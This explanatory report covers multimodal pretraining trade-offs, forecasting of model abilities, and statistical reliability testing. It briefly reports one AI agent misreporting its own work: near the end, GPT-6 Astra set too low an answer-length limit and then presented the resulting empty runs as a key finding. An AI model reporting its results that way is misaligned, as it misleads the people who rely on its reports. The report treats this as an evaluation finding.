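The repetition factor matters because developers often have too little captioned or spoken material and reuse it. A second pass over image data helped 63% as much as the same amount of new data, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. Repeated audio lost value more slowly, with a third pass helping 43% as much as new data. Earlier research on text found little loss from up to four passes. Abundant video therefore does not remove every shortage, because good captions and clean speech remain scarce.

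Training on text helped these models understand images but made them worse at generating them, whereas in both Meta experiments it improved generation. This difference may come from how the networks share parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues found that all the modalities in their models used the same experts, while the other two teams gave text and images separate feed-forward networks. If parameter sharing is the cause, much of the competition between modalities comes from design choices that a developer can change.

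The fitted law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% in three larger or differently mixed training runs. It clearly missed the ninth, the text loss of a finished language model that was trained further on four times as much image and audio data as text. That loss jumped and did not settle. Abruptly adding modalities to a finished model thus seems to make even its existing abilities harder to forecast.

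### What passes from one ability to another

Transfer also depends on what the model is learning. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, training on text improved both image interpretation and image generation. Learning to interpret images improved generation but slightly harmed text performance, while learning to generate images did little to improve the other two.

The team checked this with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, removing one concept at a time from part of the training data. When yellow objects appeared in the question-answering examples but not the drawing ones, the model could answer questions about yellow but could not draw it. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects carried over to some extent, so a model could sometimes draw arrangements it had only answered questions about.

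Leaving a concept out of the drawing data therefore may or may not stop the model from drawing it. Failing a test also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Models trained to draw a colour but not to answer questions about it failed such questions at first, then learned to answer them much faster than models that had never been trained on the colour, so a short round of fine-tuning could bring out an ability that testing had missed.

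### Better spatial reasoning in pure text

The best evidence that training on images improves a model's language ability comes from written questions about space. Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on the same 250 billion text tokens, with or without up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the multimodal models did better on mazes and maps described only in words, and their lead grew with model size.

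The extra data included captions as well as pictures, so the gain might have come from the added words. The same group ruled this out in a second experiment. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on identical text but replaced every image with blank padding for one model in each pair. Within each pair, the losses on pure text differed by at most about 0.13%. On 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with the images and 39.9% when trained without them.

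Most of the ability came from scale, since even the models trained without pictures rose from 15.1% to 39.9% as they grew. The advantage of training with pictures was 3.6 points for one small model and about 1.2 for two larger ones, and some of this could be chance because there was only one pair of models per size. The steadiest gains during training were in tasks that involve keeping track of an arrangement, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent.

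Training on images can also change how a model looks things up in text. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, scored 76.0% on a written retrieval task, while the language model it is built on scored 62.6%. To find out why, they trained a small network to read a list of coloured shapes and their labels, then give the label of one shape, such as the red one. It learned lists of up to eight shapes perfectly but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After further training in which pictures replaced some of the written lists, still with no more than eight shapes, it averaged 69.5% on long written lists.

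The text-only network had learned a positional shortcut, in effect "take the label of the third item", which failed on longer lists. Position is a poor guide in pictures, so training on them taught the network to match on content, and it kept doing so when it went back to text. Spacing out the written lists with meaningless tokens raised accuracy only to 57.5%, so practice with longer inputs explains only part of the gain. Here breadth made the network's behaviour more predictable, because its accuracy depended less on list length.

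Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found traces of this influence inside trained models. They identified a direction in the models' internal vectors associated with vision and language, and removed it while the models worked on written problems. Tasks such as mental rotation and paper folding depended on it. Switching off image input therefore does not restore the language model that would have existed without training on images, and test results from a text-only predecessor may not apply to the new model, even on text.

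### The price of a general model

Training on different kinds of data together most clearly helps the modality with less data or less structure of its own. Training on language improves image understanding, and training on general video improves navigation. Combining related specialists into one model can also help. In *WAVE* (2025), a model that learned to match text, video and audio together beat separately trained versions on seven of eight tasks, though it also had more data in total. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) reports that one encoder for images, video and audio slightly outperformed the best audio specialist on one retrieval test, 42.2% to 41.7%, and attributes the remaining gaps to limited capacity rather than interference.

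Training a model on other kinds of data as well as text seems to do little harm to its general language ability. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compared a text-only model with one of the same size that also learned from images and sound, and found that language ability neither fell nor measurably improved. Wu and colleagues estimated that a multimodal model needs 4.7% more computation than a text-only one to reach the same text loss when it trains on one multimodal token for every ten of text, and 16.9% more with three for every ten. These estimates come from models with at most 3 billion active parameters, so the figures for a leading model could be quite different.

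The trade-offs grow when a developer wants a model to perform equally well on every kind of data. In one example, Khandelwal and colleagues used their law to plan a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens. Giving equal importance to text, images and audio meant using only 9.7 trillion of the 15 trillion available text tokens and repeating the audio data more than five times, even though the repetition helped little.

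Developers can limit the loss in performance from training on different kinds of data together by choosing the mixture carefully. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested a mixture of 70% text, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation on a model with 13.5 billion parameters. Compared with a mixture that had five times as much image generation, it improved average scores for language (54.3% against 52.9%) and image understanding (43.1% against 41.4%), and the generated images matched their prompts slightly better. Introducing images early in training also helped. Models trained first on text alone and given images late attended less to the images and relied more on what they had learned from language.

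By this arithmetic, a general model is the cheaper choice for any company that wants to sell both text and image understanding. A separate image model would still need a great deal of text to work well, so the company would pay for much of the language training twice. On the figures of Wu and colleagues, an image-reading model that matches a text-only model's text loss would cost about 1.2 times as much to train as the text-only model, and could serve both groups of customers. Training both models would cost about 2.2 times as much as training the text-only model. A company that sells only a text product has less reason to pay the extra cost of image training, unless its customers need spatial reasoning.

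The case for one model that also draws and speaks is weaker, since learning to draw does little to improve its other abilities and learning from images comes at the expense of audio. This fits the leading models of late 2026, most of which read images but leave drawing and speech to separate models, although running costs and demand may matter as much. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to make models general in the inputs they accept and the tasks they perform. These comparisons leave out the work of finding and blocking abilities that a model has picked up from unrelated data. A developer that chooses its data mixture by training loss and benchmark scores will therefore tend to build a broader model than it would if it also counted that work.

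## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

A developer has to pay for a large training run before anyone can test the resulting model. Scaling laws forecast the model's loss well, but people mostly want to know whether it will be able to do things like draft a contract or explain how to make a toxin, and such abilities have turned out to be much harder to forecast.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that these models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities, inputs and outputs. The loss falls smoothly as models grow because it is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any one task is only a tiny part of that. Similarly, a season's average weather is easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. Accuracy on a single task can rise abruptly. GPT-3 models with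 fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8% and the largest, with 175 billion, managed 80%.

Inputs and outputs are open-ended too. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that got it to discuss any subject they liked. An ability may go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to keep developing these models even though the consequences of releasing them are hard to foresee, because a reliable forecast of the loss makes a large investment less risky.

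### Sudden jumps and harsh metrics

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether jumps like GPT-3's are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected dozens of examples from several model families. Typically, small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better.

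Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted that larger ones would fail too. Experts made roughly this mistake with Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance using the same general design with 540 billion parameters.

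Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had created most of these jumps through their choice of metric. Suppose a task needs 20 correct tokens in a row, with no credit for a partly correct answer. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

success rate ≈ p²⁰

| Accuracy per token | Success on a 5-token answer | Success on a 20-token answer |
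|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the longer task goes from about 1% to about 36%. On a graph this looks like a sudden new ability, although the model has improved gradually. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that succeeds about 1% of the time will more often than not score zero on 50 questions.

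Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two metrics. These were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

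An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable, which goes further than the evidence. An all-or-nothing metric is often the one that matters, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in a 20-digit account number goes to the wrong account. A developer could extrapolate the smooth accuracy per token and calculate the success rate from it, but a small error in the forecast accuracy can produce a large error in the success rate. If the developer forecasts an accuracy of 0.95 and the true figure is between 0.93 and 0.97, the success rate on a 20-token answer could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

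Some jumps also appear on continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the team also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which has no built-in threshold, and the jump remained.

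*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability, not that every ability grows smoothly.

### How many tasks scale reliably

Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump in performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

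The forecasts also depended on details that seem minor. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of conversational question answering. Which collection seemed to produce faster improvement depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. Results on a common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another, where the set-up differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

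The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may raise it. But the tasks were standard, so a developer cannot assume that performance on a new task will scale predictably without checking it on several smaller models.

### The same model trained from different seeds

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Training begins from random parameters determined by a number called the seed, and researchers usually assume that another seed would give much the same model. This assumption is roughly true for the loss but can be badly wrong for particular skills.

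In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network per size could see either a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

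The team found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they randomly reset its final layers 80 times and trained each resulting model further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required form, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The split remained when the team measured the probability of the correct answer, but the training losses formed a single smooth cluster and showed no such split. When the team repeated the experiment with a model three times the size, every version learned the format.

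The random seed can also affect which rule a model follows. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Most of the larger networks always applied the correct rule, but a few always applied the cruder one. A developer would therefore need to predict such a network's behaviour as well as its level of skill.

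Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions saved throughout training. Their study covered models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to finish a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Even models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. The probability of the right answer stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

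The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention. To repeat a sequence, one part of the network has to attend to the previous token and another has to locate the earlier copy. Both attention patterns are sparse, meaning that each token draws on only a few others. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 attention units from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that learning the patterns had been the obstacle.

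It may also explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, their combined effect on the loss will look like a smooth curve.

These findings concern elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody knows whether they hold for the leading models. Larger models learned each skill more reliably, so randomness probably matters little for skills a model can learn easily. It could still matter for skills a new model can barely learn. Those are the abilities a developer most wants to forecast, and it can usually afford only one full training run.

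### Models with equal loss

The evidence on the other side suggests that loss determines ability fairly closely. In experiments by Du and colleagues that kept the training corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, models with the same training loss performed about equally well on all twelve benchmarks, whether they had reached that loss through greater size or more data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied all three, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training corpus substantially shifted the relation between general loss and loss on particular tasks, while changing the architecture or tokenizer made little difference to it.

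A developer that keeps its data fixed can choose the design with the lower loss and be fairly confident that it is the more able model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this link between loss and ability the perplexity-capability correspondence and relies on it to compare designs with little compute.

However, a developer can infer what a new model will be able to do from its loss only if someone has already tested a model with the same loss, and a record-breaking training run is meant to reach a loss that no earlier model has reached. In Du and colleagues' experiments, someone who had tested only models with losses above 2.2 could not have predicted from their scores that models with slightly lower losses would start to solve the word problems.

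Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the correct answers rather than how often the models chose them. On a science test, one model's loss followed the predicted curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

The correspondence has exceptions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models could outperform smaller ones with the same loss, and Zhao and colleagues' split groups are another exception. These results may be compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because a broad exam averages over many skills, which hides differences in any one of them.

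### Forecasts from compute and from early training

Developers can also ask how well a model could do at best with a given amount of computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of training computation, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after fine-tuning, which serves as a practical ceiling. The estimates below are for 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what Google used for PaLM in 2022.

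| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fitted ceilings to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period fell below them. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the ceiling more often than intended because developers had found better ways to train models of the same size.

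This is a success, since the scores of individual models vary a great deal and the ceiling is much steadier. The test shows that a ceiling can last for several months, but it doesn't show that the curve can be extended to a model ten times as large, because it covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had already used. A safety team that treated the forecast for mathematics as an upper limit would have been wrong.

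More detailed data can improve forecasts further. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how other models' accuracy would develop during training, using their losses on individual tokens and their accuracy so far. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual curves based on average loss. Averaging evidently loses useful information, because two models can have the same average loss while one is much better at rare, difficult tokens. However, the predictor needs results from the first fifth of a training run, so developers can use it during training but not before.

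### The evidence from multimodal models

Almost all the results above come from text-only models. The tests with different seeds used text or artificial sequences, and the 39% figure and the ceilings come from language benchmarks. Research on multimodal models has focused more on loss than on abilities, as in the scaling laws that Tong and colleagues fitted.

The most encouraging multimodal result concerns narrow tasks. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) studied CLIP and a similar model, MaMMUT. It fitted curves to training runs that used less compute and extended them to runs that used more, where the measured results fell well within the predicted range. CLIP was better at small scales and MaMMUT at large ones. The fitted curves captured this crossover, whereas a developer who relied on one small experiment would have picked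 the wrong model for large-scale training. The tasks were sorting and finding images, which have clear scores chosen in advance and are therefore the easiest case for a forecast.

For models that answer questions about images, loss appears to be a worse guide. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, a paper from November 2026, compared training on images from the start with adding them to a finished language model. Adding them later gave a lower loss on vision and a higher loss on text, but the lower vision loss did not lead to better scores on vision benchmarks. A developer who chose this method for its vision loss would therefore give up some language ability and might not get better vision in return. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, from August 2026, predicts performance on images and text from the language model's benchmark scores and the amount of multimodal data, without using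 the model's size.

Some abilities also seem to appear late in training. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, published in 2025, tracked BAGEL, a model that interprets, generates and edits images, through its training. BAGEL learned to interpret and generate images first, then to make simple edits, and last to make edits that require reasoning. It could not spell "hello" correctly in a picture until between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion training tokens. The loss curves did not show when new abilities appeared. Because the paper followed one model at different stages of training, its results do not show how abilities depend on model size or random seed.

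Multimodal models may be harder to forecast than text-only ones for two reasons, although both are inferences. First, the relation between loss and ability depends on the training data, and adding a modality changes the data a great deal. In *More Than Seeing*, for instance, training with pictures improved written spatial reasoning but left the loss on text almost unchanged. Second, multimodal inputs can be very long, especially with video. Baherwani and colleagues found in artificial tasks that as sequences grew longer, the right attention pattern became harder to find and learning became more abrupt. A skill that depends on a few patches in a film may therefore also appear suddenly.

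### Hazardous skills

For safety, the important forecasts are about abilities that developers don't want their models to have. The average loss is almost useless for forecasting these abilities. Suppose that knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus affects one training token in a million, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by about 0.000005. If the developer's forecast of the loss is accurate to within 0.01, which would be very good, the error is still about 2,000 times as large as the change. Even if the loss matches the forecast exactly, the developer can't tell from it whether the model has learned the skill.

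A separate test for each hazard works better, but only for hazards that someone has thought of. The test also needs a sensitive metric. Making a weapon takes many steps that all have to go right, so smaller models will almost always fail even while they are improving at each step. A safety team that measures only overall success will see scores near zero and may conclude that the next model will also be safe. Measuring success at each step, or the probability the model assigns to each correct answer, would give more warning. Repeating the small training runs with several random seeds would show whether a failure was typical or due to chance.

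The more skills a model has, the more of them forecasters are likely to get wrong. If forecasts for individual skills were right 99% of the time, a model with ten skills would probably have no surprising ones, but a model with a thousand would have about ten. Nobody would know beforehand which ten they were or whether any were dangerous. The developer of a general model therefore has to keep testing it during training and test it again afterward, whatever the forecast was.

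## Predicting and testing a trained model's behaviour

Once a model is trained, anyone with access can test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from smaller models. But users still have to predict how it will do on new tasks. An accountant, for example, wants to know whether the model will get a particular spreadsheet right, and no earlier test included that spreadsheet. A task's difficulty is a weaker guide to success for models with uneven abilities than for people, but users could still rely on a model for easy tasks if it made no mistakes below some level of difficulty.

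### Errors on easy tasks

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of tasks easy enough for language models to make no mistakes. Their *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had further training to follow instructions.

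The team needed a measure of difficulty that did not depend on the models, so they chose features that make each kind of task hard for people.

| Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Unscrambling a word | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city near a given place | How little known the city is |
| Answering science questions | People's own estimates of difficulty |
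| Rearranging information, such as an agenda | Length of the text and amount of editing |

They then surveyed people and converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of the time an average person would be expected to fail. Making a word from "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97. The models received each question in 15 wordings.

Almost every model gave fewer correct answers as the questions got harder, so difficulty predicted success on average. But the models still made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

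The errors also became harder to notice. Early models often failed to give a usable answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong one. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. Human checking therefore gives poor protection on both easy and difficult questions, because people tend not to check answers to easy ones and often can't tell when an answer to a difficult one is wrong.

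A model can become less predictable while becoming more capable. The earliest models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to rely on them. But they could still fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

These models are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were anecdotes, and developers have since replaced those models too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay based on using Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, Mollick (2026) argues that the unevenness of the best models is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. If that is right, users can probably trust the best models to do sums now, but will find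 it harder to explain to each other what to watch out for.

### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A single difficulty score doesn't show why a task is difficult. A question about medieval law and a logic puzzle may be equally hard for people, but a model could answer the question and fail the puzzle. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) splits difficulty into 18 demands. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five concern areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual a task is and how much of it there is, since a question with ten easy sums gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a question with one.

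The team wrote a rubric for each demand, describing what a task looks like at each level from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving 289,944 ratings. One of the paper's examples is a classic psychology test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The question might need level 4 in understanding beliefs but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

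To profile a model, the team ran it on these questions and plotted, for each demand, how its success rate changed as the level rose. They summarised each curve as a single ability level on the same scale as the demands. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has these abilities and a new task has these demands:

abilities = (1, 2, 4, 2)  
demands = (0, 4, 1, 0)

The method predicts that the model will fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. It also shows the user what would have to change for the model to succeed. An average benchmark score provides neither the prediction nor the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but this average does not show how its chance of success differs between the easiest question and the hardest.

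For finer predictions, the team trained a small program, called an assessor, to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's demand levels and how easily someone could guess the answer. The assessor gave better estimates than predictors that used a language model's internal representation of the question or a language model fine-tuned to forecast success, especially for tasks and benchmarks absent from the assessor's training data. This matters most for a general model, because its users keep bringing new kinds of task. A company could use such estimates to send each request to the model most likely to handle it, or to pass risky requests to a person.

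The method has so far covered 15 language models. The team left out sound processing because it did not apply to those models, so profiling a model that listens, draws or moves a robot will require more rubrics. A profile also can't explain why a model might answer "Add 3913 and 92" correctly but fail "3913 + 92 =", because the two prompts make practically the same demands. More rubrics may not fix this. Profiles should help people predict which tasks are beyond a model, but they seem less suited to predicting stray errors on tasks well within its abilities.

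### Uneven performance in late 2026

Current models' success rates can still vary widely across tasks within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed work from its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The figures cover August to mid-October.

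Task length seems to predict the agents' success less well than task type does. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The difference was 11 percentage points, compared with 54 between the two types of task.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these success rates partly reflect their judgement. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed. The rate may have risen because the models improved, because researchers learned which tasks to delegate, or both. If researchers did learn this, then months of daily use would have made these experts better at predicting what the models could do.

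High benchmark scores do not guarantee acceptable work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives more detail on an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the work meets, and work that scores 65% would still go back for revision. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the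 runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A reader who saw only the report could easily have believed it, much as the people checking answers in the *Nature* study accepted plausible mistakes.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used only 11 tasks, so other tasks might give different results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Because an overall ranking can hide a weakness in one field, a law firm choosing a model would learn more by testing the candidates on its own past cases.

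The benchmarks may also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently reviewed eight of them. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and did not have enough information to assess the other four.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Some users need to know that a model will almost never fail, not just whether it is likely to get the next task right. For example, if a bank's assistant handles a million requests a day, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 mistakes a day.

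Suppose the assistant fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The bank wants to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record unlikely, meaning a chance below 5%. Since e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, it can rule out every p for which pn is more than 3. After n tests with no failures, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

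failure rate < 3 / n

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, so the bank would need about 47,000 tests for a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Thirty thousand tests are manageable for a narrow model. The hospital's mole classifier has one task and one kind of input, and the hospital may already have that many labelled photographs. Now suppose that a general model does 50 types of task and accepts text, images, video and sound. That makes 200 combinations, or cells, and a developer that wanted to certify each one separately would need:

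50 × 4 × 30,000 = 6,000,000 tests

Marking 6 million tests at a minute each would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 years of full-time work for one person. Users can also combine inputs, for example by asking aloud about a photograph. Four kinds of input can be used alone or together in 15 ways, which would raise the total to 22.5 million tests.

Even then, the developer could be 95% confident about any one cell but not about all 200 together. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, about ten would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold at once, the developer would need roughly 83,000 clean tests per cell, or 16.6 million in all.

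Software can do the marking much more cheaply, but if it misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to get the same bound on the failure rate. The tests also have to be independent. A set of 30,000 questions made by rewording 300 originals may provide little more evidence than the 300 would, and 300 tests with no failures rule out only failure rates above 1%.

### When one test counts for several cells

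A developer would need all six million tests only if success in one cell were no evidence about any other. That assumption is too pessimistic for a network that uses many of the same parameters for everything, so far fewer tests may be enough.

A tester who cares only about the overall failure rate can draw 30,000 requests at random from real use. If none of them fails, the bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate applies to all requests together, however many types there are. But rare types can still be unreliable. If one request in a thousand asks for a summary of a recorded court hearing, the sample will contain about 30 of these, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 10% for that type.

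To bound every cell, the developer has to assume something about how failures arise. Suppose that the model fails either because it misreads the input, which depends only on the type of input, or because it does the task badly, which depends only on the task. The failure rate in a cell is then roughly the sum of the two:

failure rate in a cell ≈ misreading rate + task error rate

The developer could run 32,400 tests for each of the 50 tasks, spread evenly over the four types of input, which gives 8,100 tests for each combination of task and input type. If there are no failures, each task's own error rate is below 3 / 32,400, or about 0.000093. Each type of input appears in 405,000 tests, so its misreading rate is below 3 / 405,000, or about 0.000007. The two bounds add up to 1 in 10,000. The total is 1.62 million tests instead of six million.

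The assumption nearly holds in a pipeline that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model. The model receives the same words whether the customer spoke or typed them, so tests on typed requests carry over and only the transcription needs separate tests. The two kinds of error are still not fully separate, because a misheard digit ruins a bank transfer but hardly matters in a request for a poem.

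A developer who trains one network on all kinds of data together needs evidence that behaviour carries over from one kind to another. Khandelwal and colleagues found that all the modalities in their models used the same experts, which makes carry-over more plausible, but Tong and colleagues found that the experts in theirs specialised. A model can also have a skill for one use and not another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes models that could answer questions about yellow objects but could not draw them. Researchers have therefore had to test directly whether a refusal that a model learned from typed requests also holds for pictures and speech.

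A developer can check the assumption by choosing some cells at random, testing them thoroughly and comparing the results with the prediction. This would reveal a widespread problem but probably not an isolated one. If the model behaves badly in only one of 200 cells, a random check of ten has a 5% chance of including it. It makes sense to choose some cells by likely harm instead, and to run the full 30,000 tests on a combination such as medical dosage and handwritten notes.

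### What a multimodal test suite covers

Published test suites have a different aim from this kind of certification. MMDT, short for Multimodal DecodingTrust, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the broader ones. It covers two types of model, those that turn text into images and those that answer in text about images, and examines both from six angles:

- safety, meaning whether the model produces harmful content
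- hallucination, such as describing or drawing things that should not be there
- fairness between groups of people
- privacy
- robustness to inputs that someone has altered to cause mistakes
- performance on material unlike the training data

The suite tests two types of model from six angles, which gives twelve areas, each with its own scenarios. It doesn't measure ordinary accuracy at the user's task, so a developer would have to test that as well. It also doesn't cover sound, video or robot movements. A model like Gemini Omni Flash, which produces video with sound, could therefore do well in all twelve areas with most of its combinations of input and output untested.

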